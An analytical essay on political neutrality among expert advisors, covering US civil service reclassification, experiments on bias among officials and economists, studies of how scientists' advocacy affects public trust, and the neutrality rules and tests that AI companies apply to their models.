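On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved the first posts into the category. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions, held by about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 first estimated. Nearly all were at or above the top grade of the standard pay scale. The White House budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. Many of the posts involved managing staff,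 budgets or purchasing. Some belonged to epidemiologists and other health scientists, whose role in making policy was unclear from the list.

The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* argues that an elected president relies on these officials to carry out the policies people voted for. The order adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter think they could remove a serious underperformer. These figures show a real problem, but it affects park rangers as much as policy staff. Only the democratic argument explains why the order singles out people who influence policy.

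Opponents think the change is illegal as well as a breach of the bargain. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of several lawsuits, argues that Congress wrote the phrase about policy-making posts to exclude political appointees, not career staff, from job protection. Bednar adds that removing existing job protection without notice and a hearing may violate employees' constitutional right to due process. He and other scholars also fear a return to the nineteenth-century "spoils system", in which winning parties gave government jobs to their supporters.

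Trump's 2025 order states that agencies will fill these posts on merit and not political affiliation, but it also allows dismissal for failing to "faithfully implement administration policies". The British code contains a similar duty, so the duty is compatible with an impartial civil service. But an agency head can now decide that an official has broken it without proving this to anyone independent. An official who warns that a policy will fail could look much like one who is resisting it. Officials in these posts must still keep their politics to themselves, but they no longer get job security in return for doing so.

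The category may grow. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* reported that White House officials denied any imminent plan to include more employees. But by August the State Department was looking for more posts to reclassify (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior posts because they were the easiest to defend in court.

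Judges had put some of the lawsuits on hold until Trump issued the June order, and by early December 2026 the courts had not made a final ruling on whether the new category is legal. Judges have ruled against the administration in two related disputes. In September a judge blocked a question that asked applicants for federal jobs how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders, according to AFGE (2026), the union that brought the case. In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that civil service law usurps the president's constitutional powers. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) quotes his warning that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". If the argument succeeded on appeal, presidents might not need a special category to dismiss career officials.

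### The same figures with different labels

Both sides of this dispute mostly worry about officials who deliberately resist or flatter a president. Experiments suggest that political views can also affect the judgment of officials who are trying to be impartial.

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry. Both organisations expected their staff to follow the evidence impartially. Everyone saw the same table of figures, but some read that it described a skin cream and others that it described the effect of minimum wage laws on poverty.

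Such a table is easy to misread. Suppose 200 of the 300 patients who used a cream got better, compared with 80 of the 100 who did not. More people recovered with the cream, but their recovery rate was 67%, against 80% without it, so the cream seems to do harm. A reader who likes the idea that the cream works may stop at the raw counts, while one who dislikes it has a reason to check the percentages.

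About 65% of the World Bank staff read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only about 45% did when it was about the minimum wage. Staff tended to misread the table when the correct answer conflicted with their political views. The figures were identical, so a lack of numerical skill can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence of bias in individuals, but weaker evidence of bias in the advice their organisations give. Staff answered a quick survey question alone, whereas a real report goes through several readers. Dercon himself stressed in a 2016 presentation, *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, that the results did not mean the organisations were biased.

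Discussion may reduce some of these biases. In a follow-up, a small group of DFID staff answered the questions alone and then again in pairs. A World Bank brief reports that accuracy on the politically charged table improved by 12%. Discussion also removed the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it. It made no real difference to a third bias, in which people chose differently depending on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or losses. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

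### The same statement from different authors

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, ran a larger experiment on economists, whom governments often consult. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with statements by prominent figures. Without telling the participants, they randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist or to someone outside the mainstream with a different ideology, or left it unattributed.

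Agreement was about 7% lower when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one, and about 11% lower when there was no name. Yet 82% of participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

If you can't check a claim about monetary policy, it makes sense to trust an author who has usually been right. Javdani and Chang rejected this as an explanation for the effect of authors' names, for two reasons. Economists who rely on a name as evidence should feel less confident without it, but Javdani and Chang found no change in reported confidence. Specialists should also need the name less than other economists do, but it affected both groups similarly.

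These are reasonable arguments against a purely rational explanation, but they don't prove that the bias was ideological. If participants mainly disliked unorthodox views, an unorthodox name should have reduced agreement more than no name, but it reduced it less. Deference to famous economists fits that result better. But the size of the effect differed substantially between economists with different political views, which suggests that ideology contributed. The participants were also volunteers reacting to short quotations, and most were not advising anyone.

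### Rules for a bias that officials don't notice

A rule of conduct works best when people can tell whether they are breaking it. Officials who hide an inconvenient report or campaign for a party know they are doing it. The code can deter them, and managers can discipline them. But an official who misreads a table because of its political label will sincerely believe that the advice was objective. Most of the economists already agreed that only content should count, so repeating that rule to them would probably achieve little.

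The usual ways of monitoring a code would also miss an unnoticed bias. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the Civil Service Commission monitors the code through three questions in an annual staff survey. The questions cover people's knowledge of the code and their confidence in how departments handle complaints, so someone with an unnoticed bias could give perfect answers to all three.

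Rules can be more effective if they prescribe a procedure instead of an attitude. A department could remove authors' names before officials review a paper, or have an analyst interpret a table before learning which policy it concerns. It could also require two people to read the evidence separately and then compare their conclusions. The DFID follow-up gives some support to comparing conclusions, but two colleagues with the same politics might confirm each other's mistake, which is a real risk in senior US posts because of the imbalance between parties there.

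Hiding labels also helps only with factual questions, because an official advising on whether a fall in poverty justifies the lost jobs needs to know what the figures describe.

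## Experiments and surveys on advocacy and public trust

Civil servants keep their political opinions private partly so that ministers of any party can trust them. Many scientists similarly argue that the public will stop believing experts who take sides. Researchers have tested this by showing some people an expert who takes a side and others a neutral expert, then comparing their reactions. In the studies so far, how much trust experts lose depends heavily on what they support and who is listening.

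### Four ways of speaking out

People arguing about whether experts should "get involved" often lump together four different acts. An economist might state a finding (a $17 minimum wage would cost jobs), urge action in general (Congress should do something about low pay), back a specific policy (Congress should pass the $17 bill) or endorse a candidate. Only the last two are advocacy in the strict sense of supporting a particular policy, party or candidate, though many researchers also use the word for general calls to action.

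*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* examined whether people see a scientist as more conservative when discussing the risks of marijuana, or more liberal when discussing the risks of climate change, than when discussing flu or severe weather. As its title indicates, the topic alone can affect how people see the scientist. An advisor who states findings but makes no recommendations may therefore still look partisan.

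### Backing a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional expert, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. They published the results in 2017. Jacobs describes the posts and results in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

| Act | Wilson's post | Effect on his credibility |
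|---|---|---|
| Stating a finding | Carbon dioxide has passed 400 parts per million | Used for comparison |
| Stating a finding | The same, with the risks and impacts of climate change | No significant change |
| Describing options | Pros and cons of two policies | No significant change |
| Urging action in general | People should act on climate change | No significant change |
| Backing a specific policy | Limit emissions from coal-fired power plants | No significant change |
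| Backing a specific policy | Build more nuclear power plants | Lower |

The last two posts both backed a specific policy, so advocacy alone can't explain why only one of them hurt Wilson's credibility. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher and colleagues suggested that some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. The drop in his credibility was slight, according to the Eos article *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

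These results are reassuring for scientists, but they have limits. Each post had only about 200 readers, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). One of the researchers noted in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary on the study, warned colleagues against treating it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

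Several of the same researchers then varied the topic as well as the policy. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues asked 2,453 Americans about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave only information or added a controversial or uncontroversial proposal. In the corrected results from 2019, a controversial proposal about flu lowered the credibility score by 0.38 compared with information only, while an uncontroversial one raised it by 0.22. A controversial proposal about severe weather raised the score by 0.26, and one about climate change made almost no difference. Much of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

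Advocating an uncontroversial policy may even make a scientist slightly more credible. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version was neutral. In the other, the professor told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles", said he had removed his own, and discussed government measures. His average credibility scores were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in both versions. The advocate scored slightly higher, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. His scores for expertise and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between versions.

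Some of that gain may have come from the personal tone, since the neutral professor never mentioned his own garden. The advocacy also polarised readers slightly, even on this mild topic. Readers who worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the neutral professor, while those who worried little found him less credible. The advocacy did not make people with gardens noticeably more willing to green them.

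### Endorsing a candidate

The evidence of harm is much stronger for endorsing candidates than for advocating policies. In October 2020, the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang surveyed 4,260 American adults for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about Nature's new visual design. Zhang then compared the reactions of people who preferred Biden and people who preferred Donald Trump.

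| Measure | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The figures are in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 moves someone from the middle of the group to below about 80% of it. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, average trust in Nature's knowledge would fall by about 0.37, because the small gain among Biden supporters offsets little of the loss.

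The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 23% of Trump supporters who had seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. However, the endorsement did not significantly reduce their belief in a statement, attributed to Nature, about the scientific consensus on climate change.

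Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran the analysis on Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general. Newer experiments support the claim that it spreads. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 people, covering endorsements by several journals in 2020 and 2024. Some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. Reading the excerpts reduced trust in science as an institution, mostly among moderates and conservatives.

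In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke treats these results as support for his long-standing view that scientific institutions should stay out of elections. The finding about moderates especially helps his case because it means the damage extended beyond committed opponents. He holds institutions to a stricter standard than individual scientists because an institution's authority depends on serving the whole public.

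Nature responded to Zhang's study in a 2023 editorial, arguing that staying silent can also do harm, and it endorsed Kamala Harris the next year. Its argument would be stronger if endorsements changed minds, but Zhang found little evidence that the journal's 2020 endorsement of Biden had changed anyone's view of him or Trump. The editors could still reply that they have a duty to speak even if they persuade no one. Byron Hyde's *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) accepts political involvement only in the rare cases where the benefit to science outweighs the harm from lost trust. This test is sensible in principle but hard for an editor to apply, because no one can reliably forecast the benefit or the harm before an election.

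These experiments tested journals, so they are weak evidence about budget offices or climate panels. People might react more strongly to an endorsement from CBO, because few expect it to make one. Zhang found that Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to make an endorsement lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had.

Members' advocacy may also harm their institution. Pielke recalls asking Frank Press, president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the academy never studied Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defence system. Press said that roughly 60% of the academy's members had signed a petition against the system, so he believed politicians would dismiss even a balanced report. The academy never wrote the report, so his belief was never tested and may have been wrong. But his account suggests that an advisor may stop offering advice because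 it expects no one to believe it, and experiments on trust would miss this harm.

### Showing a political identity

Scientists can reveal their politics without endorsing anyone. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) analysed Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists and ran experiments with 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. In the first experiment, participants saw invented academic profiles with different political posts and rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10 (University of Bath, *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*).

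Participants rated politically neutral scientists the most credible. Credibility fell as scientists' posts became more partisan in either direction, especially among people on the other side. Alabrese and colleagues reported in slides from 2024 that participants found a strongly Republican scientist 40% less credible than a neutral one. People also rated the scientist's research as less credible, although a post about an election doesn't show whether a laboratory result is sound.

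This result seems to conflict with the Dutch experiment, in which the advocate did slightly better than the neutral professor. But the Dutch professor wrote about gardens and named no party, while Alabrese and colleagues made political allegiance a central part of what people saw. In both studies, audiences reacted worse when they disagreed with the speaker. The invented profiles used by Alabrese and colleagues may also exaggerate the effect of political allegiance, because someone who follows a real scientist sees hundreds of posts about other things.

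### What people say they want

Surveys often show more support for advocacy than the experiments on partisanship might suggest. In a 2025 study, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 72,000 people in 68 countries. They found fairly high trust in scientists, and in almost every country most people wanted scientists to be involved in policymaking, according to van Sebille and colleagues. In an earlier study by Cologna's group, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies.

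Americans look much more divided in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Tyson and Kennedy (2024), in *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, found that 51% wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out. The wording probably explains part of the difference from Cologna's 74%, since Pew offered a reasonable-sounding alternative to advocacy and Cologna's group asked only about climate scientists. Timing may also matter, because Pew's survey followed the pandemic and Pew had found 60% in favour of an active role in 2019.

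The two parties differ sharply:

| Pew question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists should take an active role in policy debates (2024) | 51% | 67% | 35% |
| Scientists have too little influence (2024) | 41% | 61% | 22% |
| Scientists have too much influence (2024) | 20% | 7% | 34% |
| At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists (2025) | 77% | 90% | 65% |

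The last row comes from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), a survey of 5,111 adults. Together, the two surveys suggest that many Republicans trust scientists but don't want them in policy debates. Only 43% of all adults think scientists usually make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people do. So people can respect scientists' knowledge without giving them extra authority over the value judgments in a policy.

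German surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times* found a similar split. In April 2020, 81% of respondents agreed that decisions about COVID-19 should be based on science, but more people than before the pandemic agreed that it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics. The two views are consistent if people want politicians to use scientists' findings and then take responsibility for the choice.

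### Why people approve in general and object in particular

Someone who tells a pollster that scientists should speak up probably imagines them saying something sensible, and may react badly when a scientist backs a policy that seems foolish. Kotcher and colleagues write that people who accept advocacy "may still object to a specific position".

This reaction need not be simple hostility. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a scientist is a reliable judge of policy. A reliable judge is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. You are 90% sure that new nuclear plants are a bad idea, and then the scientist supports them. A reliable judge would do so if the plants were good and the judge got it right, or if they were bad and the judge got it wrong:

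chance that a reliable judge supports them = (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18

An unreliable judge would support them half the time. Your confidence that the scientist is reliable should therefore fall:

(0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.59

Now suppose your neighbour is 90% sure the plants are a good idea. By the same calculation, your neighbour's trust in the scientist rises from 80% to only 87%. This seven-point gain is smaller than the opponent's 21-point loss because trust that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. The result resembles the lopsided pattern Zhang found, though it can't prove that his participants reasoned this way.

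The calculation treats a policy as either right or wrong, but much of the disagreement may be about values. Someone who values safety far more than cost has no reason to think a scientist ignorant for weighing the two differently. Yet Trump supporters marked Nature down even more on knowledge than on impartiality. People apparently don't separate their view of an expert's knowledge from their view of the expert's politics, which is a serious problem for any advisor who wants to recommend a policy and still be trusted on the facts.

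In a 2012 experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise, scientists who wrote persuasively lost trust when readers had expected them only to inform. The loss disappeared when the scientists were open about their motives.

### The risks of silence and false balance

Staying out of an argument can also make an expert look bad. In the earlier study by Cologna's group, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest, and more concerned with society's interests. A silent expert may therefore seem fair but indifferent. Alabrese, in *Risks of Academics' Political Engagement on Social Media*, also warns that scientists who remain apolitical protect trust but risk leaving debates with less scientific information. But researchers have rarely tested silence itself. They usually compare advocates with experts who give neutral information,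 which is very different from saying nothing while a minister misquotes the evidence.

False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when they aren't. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that it misleads people even when they have the correct figures. His participants saw how many experts held each view, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided. This is good evidence that false balance harms understanding, but Koehler did not test whether it harms trust. People may well approve of a falsely balanced answer, including one from an AI system, because they don't notice the problem.

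Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, some readers saw a figure alone and others saw it with a statement of uncertainty. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers. CBO could therefore probably print a range next to its estimate of job losses without losing much public trust, even if legislators disliked it.

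Disclosing values is riskier. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) tested this with a fictional scientist who assessed the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They found preliminary evidence that a scientist who acknowledges personal values can lose credibility. The effect varied with whether readers shared the values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist recommended a policy. Rabinovich's result is more encouraging, but it concerned scientists who were already trying to persuade, and their openness may have removed a suspicion readers already had.

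An honest advisor may therefore lose trust by disclosing a value judgment that another advisor conceals. This is a reason for all advisors to disclose their value judgments in a standard form, as statistics agencies do with their definitions, so that candor doesn't make an advisor look more biased.

### Lasting trust and deserved trust

Most of these experiments measured reactions within minutes. Zhang could not tell whether the loss of trust in Nature would last, and van Sebille and colleagues did not survey their readers again. Repeated advocacy might make the effects larger, or people might get used to it.

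Surveys cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of advocacy. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, a period that included several journals' endorsements but also lockdowns, vaccine mandates and a change of president. Their confidence was slightly higher in October 2025 than in October 2023, although Nature and Scientific American had endorsed Harris in between. This is consistent with the experiments, since many Republicans probably never heard about the endorsements. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans' overall trust in scientists has been stable for half a century, but that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

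Neither the experiments nor the surveys show whether an expert deserves the trust people give them. Dave Wilson lost credibility for supporting nuclear power, but the experiment didn't test whether building more nuclear plants would be a good idea. To test whether trust is deserved, researchers would need to check experts' records, as Mandel and Barnes did for intelligence forecasts, and compare the experts' accuracy with how much people trusted them.

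## AI systems: company neutrality rules and tests of their answers

AI companies need people with opposing politics to trust the same advisor, and some now publish rules for how their models should answer contested questions. Researchers can ask these models the same questions and have people on each side rate the answers, which they can't do with private briefings to ministers.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

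Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document that describes the character it wants them to have. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. They accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but think rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They use "good values" to mean care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it, not a fixed list of correct values.

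In guidance published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who serve the public do. A nurse, for example, may have strong views on abortion law without sharing them with patients. The closest institutional parallel is the civil servant who keeps quiet about politics, although a civil servant serves one government at a time, while Claude serves all sides at once.

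Anthropic also admits that the ethics it wants Claude to have is not fully neutral between moral outlooks. This disclosure is useful because it warns users that Claude's answers rest on some moral view, but it does not show which value judgments affected any particular answer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rules for its models, instructed them to "assume an objective point of view". On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

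When a question has several serious answers, the model should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict. If half the public holds a view that few researchers support, the model could follow the rule by giving that view either half the answer or one sentence.

Someone also has to decide which questions are contested. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should give a warm yes and not dwell on the nation's unfinished work. Most Americans would probably agree with OpenAI, but some object to the celebration, so treating the question as settled is a value judgment.

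OpenAI did not let its models avoid these problems by refusing to discuss polarising topics, which it called "itself a form of agenda" because silence favours the status quo. It let users and developers, the businesses that build products on its models, choose a viewpoint. A developer could instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the person asking might not know about the instruction. British ministers also get advice from partisans, but they know which advisers are partisan because they appointed them.

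On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains a strong default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

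The ban on guessing mostly makes an old rule explicit, since the 2025 version already required a clear instruction to override the objective default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The ban matters more than it did a year earlier, because OpenAI has added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what people want. A model that remembers a user's complaints about immigration could slant its answer about deportation without being asked. Intelligence analysts do something similar when they guess which conclusion will be welcome. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

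### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty, and be nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the visibility requirement by disclosing documents such as its model's standing instructions or test results.

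The order's examples of ideological bias all come from the political left, chiefly diversity, equity and inclusion. They are a poor basis for a neutrality rule because a test built from them would miss a model that leaned right.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order. In December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts, collect basic documents about each model, and make sure that users could report bad answers. The government was therefore relying more on disclosure than on any single test of neutrality.

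The table matches these rules to the four ways of handling a value judgment.

| Rule | Approach | Closest institutional practice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude should not volunteer political opinions | Abstain | Civil servants keep their politics private |
| Anthropic states that Claude's ethics is not fully neutral | Disclose | Statistics agencies publish their definitions |
| OpenAI's models set out each side's case without taking a stance | Abstain | Congressional researchers describe arguments without endorsing any |
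| OpenAI's models call slavery and genocide wrong | Recommend | Bioethics commissions reach moral conclusions |
| Users and developers may choose a viewpoint for OpenAI's models to argue | Separate | Ministers choose a policy and officials write the case for it |
| Companies selling to the US government reveal built-in judgments | Disclose | CBO explains which baseline it used |

### Maximum equal approval

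Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, an idea they take from research on mediating conflicts. In the first section's terms, they measure whether people accept an answer as fair, not what the company intended.

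Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer receives from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

neutral answer = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier is essential to the definition. If both sides scored a refusal to answer at 0.3, the gap between their scores would be zero, but the refusal would not count as neutral if another answer could score 0.6 with both.

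Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 US issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. They collected the default answers of five models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. They also had GPT write one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

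The 7,434 American participants first stated their own position on four of the issues. They then read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counted as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. These were the average scores over all 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
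|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Applying the definition to these averages rules out Grok's and Gemini's answers, because the balanced answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one. It also rules out Llama's default answer, which Claude's beat in the same way. Of the five remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap. When the researchers applied the definition to each of the 20 issues separately, the balanced answer won on 12, and no other type won on more than three.

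Partisans approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued their side. Conservatives gave 0.74 to answers that argued their side and 0.68 to balanced ones, a drop of about 8%, and the drop among liberals was about the same. When people rated the statement "This AI response is fair", the average drop was no more than 2%. A company could therefore probably offer balanced answers without driving away many partisan customers.

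Balanced answers did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and on moving police funds to social services it lost 14% of liberals'. The researchers attribute these losses to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Results for single issues are less certain than the averages, since fewer than 200 people on average rated each type of answer on each issue.

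Even the balanced answers were not especially popular. Their score of 0.68 falls between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Some participants complained of false balance, and others found it dehumanising when a model applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem.

### Which way the answers lean

Liberals liked the default answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did, and the gap was widest for GPT. The content of these answers is a more likely cause than lower trust in AI among conservatives, because both groups liked the balanced answers about equally, and an AI wrote those too.

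The lean also varied by issue. Most of the default answers did better with conservatives on school vouchers and whether the constitution should protect hate speech. Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leans largely cancelled out, so Grok's average gap is only 0.01. A company that published only that average could call Grok the most neutral of the five, even though Grok's default answers reached the frontier on just one issue in 20.

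Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured the lean more directly in 2025. They took answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked about 10,000 Americans which party, if either, the answers favoured. Participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans may have seen a left-wing slant because people with strong views tend to see even fair coverage as biased against them, but that can't explain why many Democrats saw one too.

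Both experiments improve on older tests that scored models' answers to political questionnaires. Stray and colleagues point out that neither the midpoint of a questionnaire nor the average of public opinion is inherently neutral. Multiple-choice answers also reveal little about how a model answers open questions.

An accurate answer about whether the death penalty deters murder might please one side more than the other, so uneven approval does not prove that an answer is wrong.

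### The companies' own measures

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI found that the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When bias appeared, the model was usually expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully or escalating the user's charged language. Axios reported that GPT-5 was 30% less biased than earlier models by this measure. Stray and colleagues found that answers to charged prompts got lower approval, so two very different methods both indicate that charged questions are harder to answer well.

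The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and in practice measures a handful of behaviours. Those behaviours are worth measuring and are easier to identify than bias in general, but a model could avoid all of them and still mislead people through its choice of definition or statistic. For example, an answer could give only CBO's mean estimate of job losses, omitting the lower median, without expressing an opinion or using charged language.

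Anthropic's measure, published in November 2025, comes closest to testing even-handedness. It gives a model the same task from opposite political positions, such as arguing for and then against a policy, and compares the quality of the two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. One weakness is that the grader was itself a Claude model.

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. They add that the tests use no human raters, leave terms such as "balance" undefined and cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives. The charge of secrecy is too broad, because Anthropic released its prompts and code. Their objection to the lack of human raters is stronger, since an AI grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades if both were trained on much the same text.

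The results also depend heavily on the measure. Meta announced in 2025 that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did. In the approval experiment, Llama's average gap was 0.11 and Grok's was 0.01. Meta compared Llama with an older version of Grok, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one could easily be misled.

### Is neutrality impossible?

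Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral, because training text contains political assumptions, developers make choices that favour some views, and readers interpret the same answer differently. But they hold, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They suggest approximating it through methods such as refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, being open about bias, and offering the public a range of models with different outlooks.

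Whether an advisor can be neutral depends on what neutrality means. No useful advisor can be neutral in its effects. Stray and colleagues argue that a model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. Neutrality in intention is more achievable, because a company can decide not to favour a party, even if it sometimes fails. Researchers can measure a third kind, acceptance by both sides. The balanced answers came very close to it on average, but were much further from it on abortion.

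The experiment supports the claim that developers can get closer. GPT's gap was 0.12 with its default instructions and fell to 0.01, without retraining, when the researchers asked it for a balanced answer.

When measures of neutrality disagree, it is less clear what it means for a model to be "closer" to neutral. A model that refuses every political question would do well on a test of perceived slant, because readers would have no slant to notice. But OpenAI treats such refusals as a fault, and Stray and colleagues note that they could get much less approval than a real answer would. Developers therefore have to make a value judgment about which kind of neutrality to aim for before they can approximate it.

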